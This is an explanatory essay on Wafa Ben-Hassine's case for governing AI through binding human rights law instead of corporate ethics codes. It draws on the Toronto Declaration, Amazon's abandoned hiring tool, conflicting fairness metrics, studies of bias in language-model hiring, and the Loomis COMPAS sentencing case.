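# Wafa Ben-Hassine's case for governing AI by human rights law rather than ethics codes

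## Wafa Ben-Hassine and the choice between human rights law and ethics codes

Wafa Ben-Hassine, a human rights lawyer who works on technology policy, argues that binding human rights law should govern artificial intelligence and that companies' own principles cannot replace it. On this view, states must keep AI systems from violating people's rights, companies must check for harm before and after they release a system, and anyone a system has wronged must have a real way to challenge the decision.

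### Career

In 2011 Tunisians elected a Constituent Assembly to write a new constitution, and Ben-Hassine went to work for one of its members. According to the World Economic Forum's biographical page *Wafa Ben-Hassine*, she was the country's first legislative aide and helped draft parts of the constitution's preamble. She later studied counter-terrorism and cybercrime laws in Arab states on a fellowship at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group. She then moved to Access Now, a non-profit that defends human rights online. Access Now's *Wafa Ben-Hassine (Archived Bio)* describes her as head of its policy and advocacy work in the Middle East and North Africa.

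Much of that work involved comparing national laws with the human rights commitments of the states that passed them. The posts that Access Now lists under her name for 2017 and early 2018 include a campaign against a biometric identity card in Tunisia and a protest at the jailing of a Tunisian blogger. In September 2018 she spoke before the UN Human Rights Council about Egypt's new cybercrime and media laws, which Access Now opposed because it believed they would permit censorship and surveillance. International law would appeal to a lawyer in that position because no government or company can rewrite it alone. But she was often fighting binding statutes, so her call for binding rules on AI has to mean rules that meet human rights standards, not just any law a parliament passes.

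Ben-Hassine later co-chaired the World Economic Forum's council on human rights and the "Fourth Industrial Revolution", the Forum's name for the spread of AI and related technologies. She then joined Omidyar Network, the philanthropic firm of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar. The Forum lists her as Director of Programs and Policy there, where she works on online safety and the governance of technology and AI. The firm's leadership holds a similar view of companies governing themselves. In an Associated Press story that The Republic carried in March 2026, Omidyar Network's incoming chief executive, Michele Jawando, argued that responsible AI should not be one company's mantra and complained that "we don't have a public governance framework".

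Ben-Hassine has served on a steering committee of the Partnership on AI, which fits less well with the rest of her biography. Large technology companies founded the Partnership in 2016 to develop good practices for members to follow voluntarily. Access Now resigned from it in October 2020, after finding that membership had not changed how the companies behaved. Ben-Hassine's service on the committee suggests that she sees some value in voluntary standards.

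### Human rights law, ethics codes and the UN Guiding Principles

International human rights law consists of the treaties and custom that legally bind states to respect, protect and fulfil people's rights. Its best-known text is the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Two 1966 treaties turned most of the Declaration into legal obligations for the states that ratify them. One covers civil and political rights such as privacy, free expression and a fair trial, and the other economic, social and cultural rights such as health, work and social security.

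The definition gives states three duties. A state must respect a right by not violating it, so its police may not detain people arbitrarily based on a computer's risk score. It must protect a right by stopping others from violating it, for instance by regulating how banks use lending algorithms. It must fulfil a right by taking active steps so that people can enjoy it, such as funding a regulator with the staff to examine those algorithms. National courts, regional courts and UN committees apply this law, but the force of their decisions varies widely.

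An ethics code, by contrast, is a set of principles for AI that a company or other body adopts voluntarily and that no court or regulator enforces. Its wording can overlap almost entirely with that of human rights law, since both cover fairness, privacy and accountability, but the two differ in who can insist on compliance. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan applicant because of her ethnicity. With only the bank's fairness principle to rely on, she can complain to the bank, which then decides whether it has kept its promise. She can take the bank before an independent judge if the state has carried out its duty to protect by passing a law against discrimination.

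The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights lie somewhere between a treaty and a code. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed them in 2011, and they have three parts:

- States have a duty to protect people against human rights abuses by others, companies included.
- Companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, whether or not the local government does its part. They meet it chiefly through human rights due diligence, the continuing work of finding, preventing, reducing and reporting the harm they may do.
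- Victims must have access to an effective remedy, through the courts or through other procedures.

Ben-Hassine relied on this scheme at a panel in Paris in November 2018, recorded in the live captions of the Internet Governance Forum's *Accountability for Human Rights* (2018). She said that technology companies have a responsibility for human rights independent of states' obligations. Another panellist, evidently Scott Campbell of the UN human rights office, joked that she had taken all of his talking points.

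The Guiding Principles are not a treaty, however, and create no new legal obligations, so a company that ignores them breaks no international law. "Binding" therefore accurately describes what Ben-Hassine's position requires of states, but what it requires of companies remains a standard of conduct until a legislature makes it law.

### The AI principles of 2018

Ben-Hassine spoke in Paris when AI principles were most fashionable. EuroDIG's workshop reading list *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics and the Future of Work* (2018), for example, includes guidance on "ethically aligned design" from the engineers' association IEEE, the Montreal Declaration on responsible AI, and the Toronto Declaration, a civil society statement on equality and non-discrimination in machine learning. The Toronto Declaration differs from the other two because it starts from duties that states already have under human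 rights law.

Google's principles of June 2018 are the best-known company code. Chief executive Sundar Pichai published them after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's software analysed drone footage. They set out seven objectives, among them avoiding unfair bias and being accountable to people, and four kinds of application that Google would not pursue. The four included weapons, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. Although the code included human rights from the start, nobody outside Google had the power to rule that the company had breached it.

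In October 2018 Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure that the work would fit its AI principles. But in February 2025 the company deleted the principles' list of applications it would not pursue, which included weapons and surveillance. It did not need a legislature's approval, and people who had relied on the promise had nowhere to appeal. A state can also repeal a statute, but it has to do so in public and remains answerable under any treaty that applies.

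Critics saw "ethics-washing" in such codes, meaning that a company publishes principles, or sets up an ethics board, to look responsible and put off regulation. The technology policy scholar Ben Wagner helped spread the term with a 2018 essay, *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, reproduced by openparliament.ca, he said, "Ethics don't substitute fundamental rights." He did not want companies to give up ethics, but asked that those who choose it take it seriously, with outside participation, outside oversight, transparent decisions and a list of standards that is not arbitrary.

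Those criteria are more useful than the accusation of ethics-washing, which is about motive and therefore hard to prove. Anyone can check whether a code has outside oversight. Google tried to add outside oversight in March 2019 by announcing an external advisory council, but dissolved it little more than a week later after a dispute over its membership.

Criticism of ethics codes extended beyond companies. David Reichel, of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, mentioned on the Paris panel that a European Commission expert group was writing what amounted to an ethics code. When the group published its guidelines in April 2019, one of its own members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the result ethics-washing. He had helped to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and complained that other members had weakened them.

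A separate objection, made by Saslow and Lorenz (2019) in *Artificial Intelligence Needs Human Rights*, is that the codes' principles change with whoever writes them and that people interpret even the shared ones very differently. They added that American and Chinese companies often dominate the debate and may spread ideas of ethical AI that conflict with other countries' values. Human rights law has an advantage here because states from every region negotiated and ratified its main treaties. According to the Geneva Academy's *The Digital Society and Human Rights* (2019), a note for an event on AI, a human rights approach also provides a common language for describing harms and "clear parameters" for what the law permits.

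Calling human rights law "clear" may be too generous. Reichel told the Paris audience that Europe had quite a good legal framework on discrimination but very little case law on algorithms, so nobody yet knew where courts would draw the lines. Still, judges have the job of clarifying a vague treaty article over time, whereas only the company interprets a vague company principle.

### What Access Now published

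Access Now took part in this debate mainly through its institutional work. In May 2018 it hosted the launch of the Toronto Declaration at its RightsCon conference. In November it published *Human Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, with Lindsey Andersen as lead author. The report examines how AI could affect each right in the main human rights treaties. For example, it treats the use of risk scores in criminal courts as an issue of the rights to liberty and a fair trial.

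The report is more conciliatory toward ethics than the slogan "rights, not ethics" suggests. Andersen thinks ethics and human rights can reinforce each other, but she favors human rights because they are more universal and better defined, and because they provide accountability and redress. The report therefore recommends that companies go beyond internal ethics policies and build processes that make their systems transparent, explainable and open to challenge. A company could keep its ethics code and satisfy Access Now if it also built these processes.

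### What Ben-Hassine herself said

The record of Ben-Hassine's own statements in this area is short.

| Date | Place | Subject | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2018 | Internet Governance Forum, Paris | Unfair bias in AI, duties of states and companies, human oversight | Live captions, with errors |
| 5 March 2019 | UNESCO Mobile Learning Week, Paris | AI and disinformation | Access Now post on her author page |
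| 2019 | UN Chronicle | Government policy for the internet | Article |
| Late May 2019 | AI for Good summit, Geneva | AI in criminal justice, impact assessments, remedy, penalties | Paraphrase in an event report |
| April 2021 | World Economic Forum's Global Technology Governance Summit | Trust in technology companies | News report with quotations |

None of these sets out the contrast between human rights law and ethics codes at length. The closest is an exchange near the end of the Paris session, in which an audience member from the Danish Institute for Human Rights, rather than Ben-Hassine, drew the contrast. He said that companies which believe their core business does good tend to forget its human rights implications. He called ethics much more abstract than human rights, which have established processes and interpretation behind them. One panellist recommended that companies learn from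 their peers. Ben-Hassine welcomed the idea and added that the state should put regulation in place.

In the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Ben-Hassine hesitated over how forceful that regulation should be: "I want to say forces, but it makes the process easier". She added that technical standards can usefully complement regulation, by which she meant national rules on non-discrimination and similar matters. Her position is milder than a demand for compulsion and leaves room for voluntary work, but it gives governments the main responsibility for rules.

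By the following May, Ben-Hassine was firmer. She argued at the Geneva panel that breaking the rules should cost companies a significant part of their revenue, according to Digital Watch's *Human dignity and inclusive society in practice* (2019). An ethics code carries no such penalty. Digital Watch dates the panel to 31 May, while Surber (2019), in *AI, Human Dignity and Inclusive Societies*, dates it to 29 May.

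The two written pieces add less than their titles suggest. Access Now's *AI and disinformation* speaks for the organisation as "we" and does not discuss ethics codes. It does make the related argument that asking platforms to flag or remove false stories is not enough while their business model rewards sensational ones, so governments need data protection, privacy and competition laws. Here too, Access Now wants a particular kind of law, and it warns against laws on "fake news", citing Egypt, where the offence is so vague that it serves to silence people.

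Ben-Hassine's UN Chronicle article, *Government Policy for the Internet Must Be Rights-Based and User-Centred* (2019), is about the internet in general. Ben-Hassine argues that laws and policies must rest on fundamental rights because nearly every aspect of life is becoming digital. Neither the article's title nor its summary mentions AI, and it would be a stretch to cite it as an argument about AI ethics. Ben-Hassine's 2021 remarks, reported in *Tech companies can’t make tech more trustworthy on their own, expert says* (Cheney, 2021), also concern technology companies in general.

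Other writers, rather than Ben-Hassine, draw the contrast between human rights law and ethics codes. Andersen draws it for Access Now, and Saslow and Lorenz do so at greater length. *Governance with teeth* (2019), by the London free expression organisation ARTICLE 19, recommends that governments and developers root AI in constitutional guarantees and human rights standards "without dilution or exception". Ben-Hassine's fellow panellists in Geneva also came close to drawing the contrast. Regina Surber, of the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace, warned that technology companies were setting principles ahead of regulators, and Mark Latonero, of the research institute Data & Society, insisted that existing human rights law already offers a globally recognised framework. Ben-Hassine was more practical and spent her time on the panels describing what states and companies would have to do.

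## What states and companies must do to prevent discrimination by AI

### The Toronto Declaration

The duties that Ben-Hassine described in Paris in November 2018 follow the Toronto Declaration, in places almost word for word. Amnesty International and Access Now had published the declaration that May under the full title *Protecting the right to equality and non-discrimination in machine learning systems*. Five policy specialists from the two organisations wrote the original text, and about thirty people edited it at a one-day meeting before the launch. According to the declaration's *Authors* page, the meeting took place at the offices of a company, Element AI, and the participants included a policy manager from Facebook and someone from Omidyar Network, Ben-Hassine's later employer. The page does not list Ben-Hassine as a lead drafter, steering committee member or participant, so the text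 is her organisation's work rather than her own.

Human Rights Watch and the Wikimedia Foundation endorsed the Declaration at its launch, and the drafters hoped that companies and states would adopt it too (Access Now 2018), but that seems not to have happened. By April 2024 the Toronto Declaration's list of endorsers had 24 civil society organisations, three academic centres and six individuals, but nobody under the heading "Tech sector". No government had signed either, although Užupis, an artists' quarter of Vilnius that calls itself a republic, had.

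The Declaration has no legal force of its own. Access Now's announcement described it as an ethics framework "that is legally binding", which confuses the text with the law behind it. The Declaration is worded more carefully and affirms obligations that already exist. A court could not find a state in breach of the Declaration, but it might find the state in breach of a treaty that the Declaration cites, such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which prohibits discrimination in any field that public authorities regulate.

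The part about companies has a weaker basis because it draws mainly on the UN Guiding Principles. A company that endorsed the Declaration would therefore adopt something close to an ethics code, though its content would come from human rights law. The drafters probably would not have minded this comparison, since they offered human rights law as a foundation for "developing ethical frameworks".

The text covers machine learning, meaning systems that learn patterns from data. It introduces the relevant law, then discusses states, companies and remedies in turn.

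### The duties of states and companies

The moderator in Paris, Bernard Shen of Microsoft, asked Ben-Hassine whether governments and businesses have the same duties. According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, she answered that they do not. States may not violate rights, or support practices that do, when they design or use an AI system, and they must also protect people against abuses by others. A company's responsibility does not depend on the state, so it cannot excuse its conduct by saying that local law permits it.

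Ben-Hassine worried that governments were handing decisions to private vendors whose engineers "are not elected officials" and whose design choices amount to policy that the people affected never see. Under the Toronto Declaration, a public body that buys an AI system keeps all its own obligations and should make the vendor carry out human rights due diligence. It should investigate the system for discrimination before buying it, where possible, and keep testing it in use. It should also tell the public where it uses machine learning, and in high-risk settings it should not use "black box" systems, whose workings nobody can properly examine.

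The state's main duty regarding private use of AI is to legislate. The Declaration calls for binding laws against discrimination by companies, and for regulatory oversight of private uses of machine learning that carry a risk of discrimination.

For companies, Ben-Hassine named three steps of due diligence. The Declaration has the same three.

| Step | Ben-Hassine in Paris | Toronto Declaration |
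|---|---|---|
| Identify | "identify potential discriminatory outcomes" | The same words |
| Prevent | "take action to prevent and mitigate" discrimination | The action must be "effective", and the company must track how well it works |
| Disclose | Be transparent about the other two steps | The same, with details of the risks and of what the company did about them |

Ben-Hassine's shorter version omits the Declaration's strictest rule for companies, that they should not deploy a system where the risk of discrimination is too high or impossible to reduce. It also omits independent audits of systems that pose a significant risk.

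She went further than the Declaration in one respect, telling the panel that companies should make their systems explainable so that independent bodies and the people affected can scrutinise them. The Declaration has nearly the same sentence, but about the public sector's use of machine learning. She may have meant to extend the duty to companies, or she may have been compressing a long document into a short answer. Her later remark that technical standards can complement regulation also closely matches the Declaration. Her Paris remarks are best read as Access Now's position, which she was there to present.

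### Direct and indirect discrimination

The Declaration uses a UN definition of discrimination, which covers treating people differently on grounds such as race or sex when this has "the purpose or effect" of impairing their equal rights. The word "effect" matters for machine learning because a developer can build a discriminatory system without intending to.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic, such as sex or ethnic origin. A hiring program that deducts points from women discriminates directly. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A program that deducts points for gaps in employment may do this, since more women than men interrupt their careers to raise children.

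An employer's defences depend on whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* that under EU law an employer can defend the rule about employment gaps by showing that it serves a legitimate aim and that the means are appropriate and necessary. The law permits direct discrimination only where a statute spells out an exception. Under the Declaration, companies should look for both kinds of discrimination.

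### Amazon's abandoned hiring tool

A month before the Paris panel, Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018) on a program Amazon had built to rank job applicants. Sana Khareghani, who headed the British government's Office for Artificial Intelligence, raised the case on the panel. The captions attribute her remarks to Ben-Hassine, but the moderator replied "Thank you, Sana", and Digital Watch's report on the Internet Governance Forum session credits the example to Khareghani. She believed Amazon had fixed the tool. Shen corrected her, saying that from what he had read, the company could not fix it and had stopped using it.

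Shortly afterwards, Ben-Hassine said that the standards of responsibility and accountability for human decisions still apply when an AI system is used. She did not apply her three steps to Amazon's tool, but Dastin described the tool in enough detail for others to do so.

Amazon's team began work in 2014 and built 500 models, each for a particular kind of job and location. The models learned from résumés sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men, and rated candidates from one to five stars. By 2015 Amazon knew that the tool was not rating applicants for technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. It marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on male engineers' résumés.

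To identify such outcomes, a company following the Declaration would check during development whether its data are unrepresentative or reflect past bias, and consult the groups likely to be harmed. Counting the résumés by sex would have warned Amazon before it trained anything. After training, its engineers could have taken pairs of identical résumés, added "women's" to one of each pair, and compared the star ratings. That test would have exposed the penalty on the word but not the preference for "executed", which shows up only in a comparison of scores for many similarly qualified men and women. Amazon discovered the bias within about a year, so its record on this step is fairly good.

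The bias is harder to classify in law. Grazioso and colleagues think that algorithms mostly discriminate through proxies, neutral-looking data that stand in for a protected characteristic, and that the law on indirect discrimination therefore usually applies. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) points to scholarship that would treat some of these cases as direct discrimination, which an employer generally cannot justify. The bias over verbs looks like indirect discrimination, because plenty of women "execute" projects. A rule against graduates of women's colleges is a better candidate for direct discrimination, since it affects almost nobody but women.

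Amazon would have struggled to show that even favoring certain verbs was necessary for finding good engineers. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and according to Dastin's sources its results were close to random.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral towards the particular terms it had found, but Dastin's sources conceded that the models might still discriminate in other ways. The Declaration also calls for corrections to the training data and the model's design, continued monitoring, and an outside audit if the risk is significant. If these measures fail, the company should not deploy the system. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017, which is the result the Declaration would require, though the tool's poor recommendations may have been reason enough.

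It is also unclear whether Amazon had already deployed the tool. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at its recommendations but did not rely on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

Amazon failed most clearly on transparency. Under the Declaration, it should have published the risks and the specific instances of discrimination it found, and told affected applicants how to challenge the outcome. The public learned of the tool from five anonymous people about three years after the company had found the problem. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told Dastin that suing over automated hiring is very difficult because applicants may never know that an employer used it.

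If Amazon had had an ethics code promising "fairness", someone on the Edinburgh team could have believed in 2015 that neutralising the word "women's" kept the promise. The code would not have settled whether fairness also requires men and women to have equal chances of a high score, when to give up on a tool that keeps finding proxies, or whether to tell the women it marked down. Amazon did make a general promise of this sort. In an earlier version of Dastin's article, carried by Arab News (2018), the company said it was committed to workplace diversity and equality, and it has since written of "equitable candidate experiences".

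A company could make its own ethics code much better by adding the three steps, but it would still be the only judge of whether it had followed them. The steps also leave open the technical problem of what to measure when trying to identify discriminatory outcomes.

### When measures of fairness conflict

Layla El Asri, a research manager at Microsoft, suggested a simple test of fairness to the Paris panel. Under this test, a trained model counts as fair if its error rate is the same for women and men, or for people of different ages and races.

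The difficulty appears in a hypothetical case where two groups of 1,000 people apply for jobs. Half of Group A is qualified, but only a fifth of Group B is. In both groups, a screening tool recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants the tool recommends | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified applicants the tool recommends | 100 | 160 |
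| Total errors | 200 | 200 |
| Share of the group recommended | 50% | 32% |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 80% | 50% |

The tool passes El Asri's test, but people from Group B are much less likely to be recommended, and an employer has less reason to trust the recommendations they do receive. The employer could equalise the groups' chances by recommending more people from Group B or fewer from Group A, but the error rates would then differ. Better programming cannot remove this conflict as long as the groups differ and the tool is imperfect. Grazioso and colleagues found that equal selection rates and equal error rates can coexist when a decision has more than two possible outcomes, but only under very specific conditions.

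An audience member in Paris raised the best-known real case, COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. As Grazioso and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, the program had classed Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Its developer answered that the scores predicted reoffending equally well for both groups. Both claims were right, which was possible because the two groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

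El Asri's measure is also weak because it assumes the decisions recorded in the data were correct. If a manager had rejected every woman for ten years, a model could copy those decisions without a single error for either sex. In Amazon's case, the records that would have defined a "good" candidate came from the same male-dominated industry that had produced the bias.

David Reichel, of the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, gave the panel an example with sound data. Men have more car accidents than women, so an insurer that knows nothing about how its customers drive will find that sex predicts claims. Shen suggested that a higher price for men is then not unfair, because it is statistically accurate. Reichel replied that insurers may not set different premiums by gender. He was evidently thinking of a 2011 judgment by the EU's Court of Justice. Statistics could not settle whether a careful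 man should pay for other men's accidents, and the court decided that he should not.

Unlike a measure of error, discrimination law lists the characteristics that deserve protection and provides a test for whether a disadvantage is justified. The EU definition of indirect discrimination covers a rule that *would* put a group at a disadvantage, so an auditor can apply it before anyone has lost a job. In a lawsuit, if an applicant's statistics are strong enough for a court to presume discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none.

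Grazioso and colleagues note, however, that neither the EU's data protection regulation nor its AI Act specifies how to measure bias. *Co-designing for Compliance* (2026) points out that a court may find a system discriminatory even if it scores well on a fairness metric, or may accept a disadvantage that has a proportionate justification. The ban on indirect discrimination is closer to a "standard" than to a "rule", in the terms of *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (posted in 2025), because the outcome depends on all the circumstances of a case.

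The law is flexible enough for situations that no legislator foresaw, but it gives an engineer no number for checking in advance whether a 32% selection rate is acceptable. An applicant has a harder problem. She needs evidence of a pattern to start a case, and *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (posted in 2025) warns that trade secrets may keep it from her.

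### Bias in AI hiring in 2026

Employers can now give a résumé to a general-purpose language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, without training a model on their own records. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested fourteen such models with pairs of fictitious applicants who differed only in name, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. Each model judged 24,024 pairs against about 6,000 real ads for entry-level U.S. jobs, answering only "yes" or "no" to a first interview.

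The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose White names 2.12 percentage points more often than Black names. That is somewhat worse than the 1.6-point gap an earlier experiment found among large American employers. None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of tests. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender bias favoured women, one of them by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap on race or gender.

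So machine learning does not inevitably produce the bias found in Amazon's tool, and developers seem to have changed that bias considerably. Gao and colleagues suspect that the change comes from the training companies give a model after it has learned from raw text, though they did not test that explanation. The reversal is not a legal defence, because preferring women's names discriminates against men. It also strengthens the Declaration's case for testing throughout a system's life. An employer that checked its software in 2023 and then moved to a newer model could have ended up with the opposite bias.

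The experiment is better at finding direct discrimination than indirect discrimination. The two résumés in each pair differ only in the name, so a model that favoured the word "executed" would favour both equally. The test could therefore miss most of what went wrong at Amazon. Gao and colleagues also tested only the models themselves, while employers often buy screening products that combine a model with other software.

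In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday, which supplies one such product, must face claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The judge has not found that they did. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports the allegation that Workday's software weeded out people who had applied for jobs at other companies. The case therefore tests the responsibility of the software's supplier, not that of the employers who used it.

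## Accountability and remedy when an AI system violates someone's rights

A lawsuit such as the one against Workday comes after people have already lost something. Ben-Hassine wanted protection to begin before anyone switches a system on. She set out much of this at the AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva in late May 2019. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, hosted the summit and counted more than 2,000 participants from over 120 countries (*3rd AI for Good Global Summit targets impact on a global scale*, 2019). According to ICT4Peace, her panel closed a track called "AI, Human Dignity & Inclusive Society".

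Digital Watch paraphrased Ben-Hassine as saying that states are responsible for developing human rights impact assessments before AI is deployed and for establishing procedures for remedy. On the same panel, she called for penalties that cut into a company's revenue. She had also called for human oversight and for explanations that affected people can understand, on the Paris panel six months earlier.

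In Geneva, Ben-Hassine named the growing use of AI in criminal justice as a key concern for the future, so a criminal sentence is a fair test of all five demands, though she did not choose this example herself.

### The sentencing of Eric Loomis

Wisconsin prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. According to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the judge then received a background report that included a risk assessment from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three of its scales.

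The report included a warning that the scores were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still asked the judge to use them in sentencing. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as "an individual who is at high risk to the community", ruled out probation, and imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years of initial confinement.

### Before deployment

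A human rights impact assessment is a study of how a system may affect people's rights. The system's users carry it out before deployment and repeat it while the system is in use. Ben-Hassine wanted one because a technology has to suit the place where people use it. Wisconsin's corrections department, for example, chose COMPAS as the statewide tool in 2012, but four years later nobody had completed a study of whether it predicted accurately for Wisconsin's population. The program compared Loomis with a national sample, and its developer, Northpointe, had designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not sentencing. Even a basic assessment would have raised both problems.

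The Toronto Declaration calls for checks before a system is purchased and during its use, and for affected people to have decision-making power in its design and testing. It also calls for a way to obtain remedy to be in place before deployment. Ben-Hassine made a similar point in Paris when she said that a risk assessment should cover how to remedy the possible outcomes.

Scott Campbell, of the UN human rights office, gave the Paris audience an example of an assessment that came too late. After the UN severely criticized Facebook's role in the ethnic cleansing in Myanmar, the company had an independent body assess its effect on human rights there and published the result. It was also using more AI to find and remove hateful posts, which Campbell saw as a new risk to free expression. An assessment may therefore also have to cover the measures a company takes in response to the harm.

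Ben-Hassine's argument about vendors' unelected engineers also applies to accountability and remedy, because a public body that buys a system takes on the vendor's choices. Suppose a state allows judges to consider the risk of reoffending. Somebody then has to decide whether an arrest counts as reoffending or only a conviction does, how much a defendant's age should matter, and what score makes a person "high risk". If officials made these policy choices, instead of a company's engineers building them into a product, voters could remove the politicians in charge and a defendant could read the rule.

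In Loomis's case, neither he nor the state's lawyers could prove how COMPAS used sex to assess risk, because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The state's lawyers thought COMPAS compared each offender with others of the same sex, while Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. A legislature might debate for months whether to rate men as more dangerous.

The argument's objections to secrecy and lack of accountability are stronger than its complaint that engineers are unelected, since most civil servants are unelected too. A government can address the first two problems when it negotiates the contract. The Declaration recommends that states specify which bodies or individuals are legally responsible for decisions made with machine learning.

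### Human oversight

According to the Internet Governance Forum's captions, Ben-Hassine told the Paris panel that there should "always be a human in the loop" in high-risk areas such as criminal justice, access to health care and border control. Later in the session she extended this to every decision that AI makes, especially those that someone appeals or considers discriminatory. The wider version would require a person to check even the decisions of spam filters, so the narrower one is the better guide to her position. The Toronto Declaration calls for independent oversight of systems, by judges where necessary, but not for a person in each decision.

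In Loomis, the judge was the human in the loop. The protection a human reviewer gives depends on how readily people overrule a machine. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* describes reviewers who "rubber stamp" a computer's advice because they lack the time or skill to do otherwise, or because following it reduces their own responsibility. Researchers call this automation bias.

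*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) recounts an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The researchers had made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of cases correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Among very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

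Other studies find much less deference. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people abandoned their own answer for the AI's wrong one less than 10% of the time, both in a sample from the US military academy at West Point and in one from the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine used people with no stake in the task, such as online workers guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker for experts doing tasks close to their real jobs.

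The findings on judges are also mixed. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, cites one study in which judges followed a risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time and several in which people often overrode such recommendations. The 70% figure doesn't show how often judges deferred to the tool, because they may have agreed with it independently. Overriding a tool also doesn't necessarily make a decision fairer. The review describes research by Stevenson and Doleac in which race helped predict when judges departed from an algorithm's sentencing advice, and Black offenders received longer sentences.

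Reviewers who know a system's weaknesses may do better. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), people made parole decisions alone, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus an explanation of its fairness. As the title indicates, the explanation made their decisions fairer. Ben-Hassine's demand therefore also needs to specify what the human reviewer must know and how much time they must have.

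### Explanations that people can understand

Ben-Hassine acknowledged in Paris that many systems are too complex for people to trace how they reach a recommendation. She asked how to make these systems understandable to the people they affect, but offered no method. Layla El Asri of Microsoft was sceptical of one popular approach, training a second model to put the first one's reasons into words, because it adds "noise on top of noise".

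Loomis received bar charts of his scores and a list of 21 questions with his answers. One answer recorded that the police had arrested him 12 times. He could have corrected that number if it was wrong, but he could not learn how much it had raised his score or whether having eight arrests instead would have changed it.

He at least knew about COMPAS, whereas many job applicants may never learn that an AI decision harmed them. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, divides a challenge to such a decision into six steps, of which learning of the harm is the first and getting an explanation is the second. A right to an explanation is therefore of little use without a duty to notify.

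European courts have said more about what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that whoever is responsible for such an assessment must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", so that the person can understand how it used their data (SmarterArticles, *The Hollow Explanation*, 2026). Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, which is close to what Ben-Hassine asked for. The same article reports 2026 research showing that the most popular technical methods of explanation cannot reveal whether a decision was wrong. A rejected customer may therefore learn that her address lowered her score but still have to argue that it was wrong to count it against her.

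### Why Loomis lost

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process. He argued that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula, that the court had sentenced him using group statistics rather than as an individual, and that the program took his sex into account.

In July 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three of Loomis's arguments without a dissent. The court reasoned that he had seen the same report as the judge and could check his own answers. It found that the score was not the determining factor, because the seriousness of the crime and his record also counted against probation. It also concluded that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his sex.

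The court did restrict the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or as the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live under supervision. Every background report that contains a score must include a warning to the judge that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups, that some studies have raised concerns about race, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin, and that its developer did not design it for sentencing.

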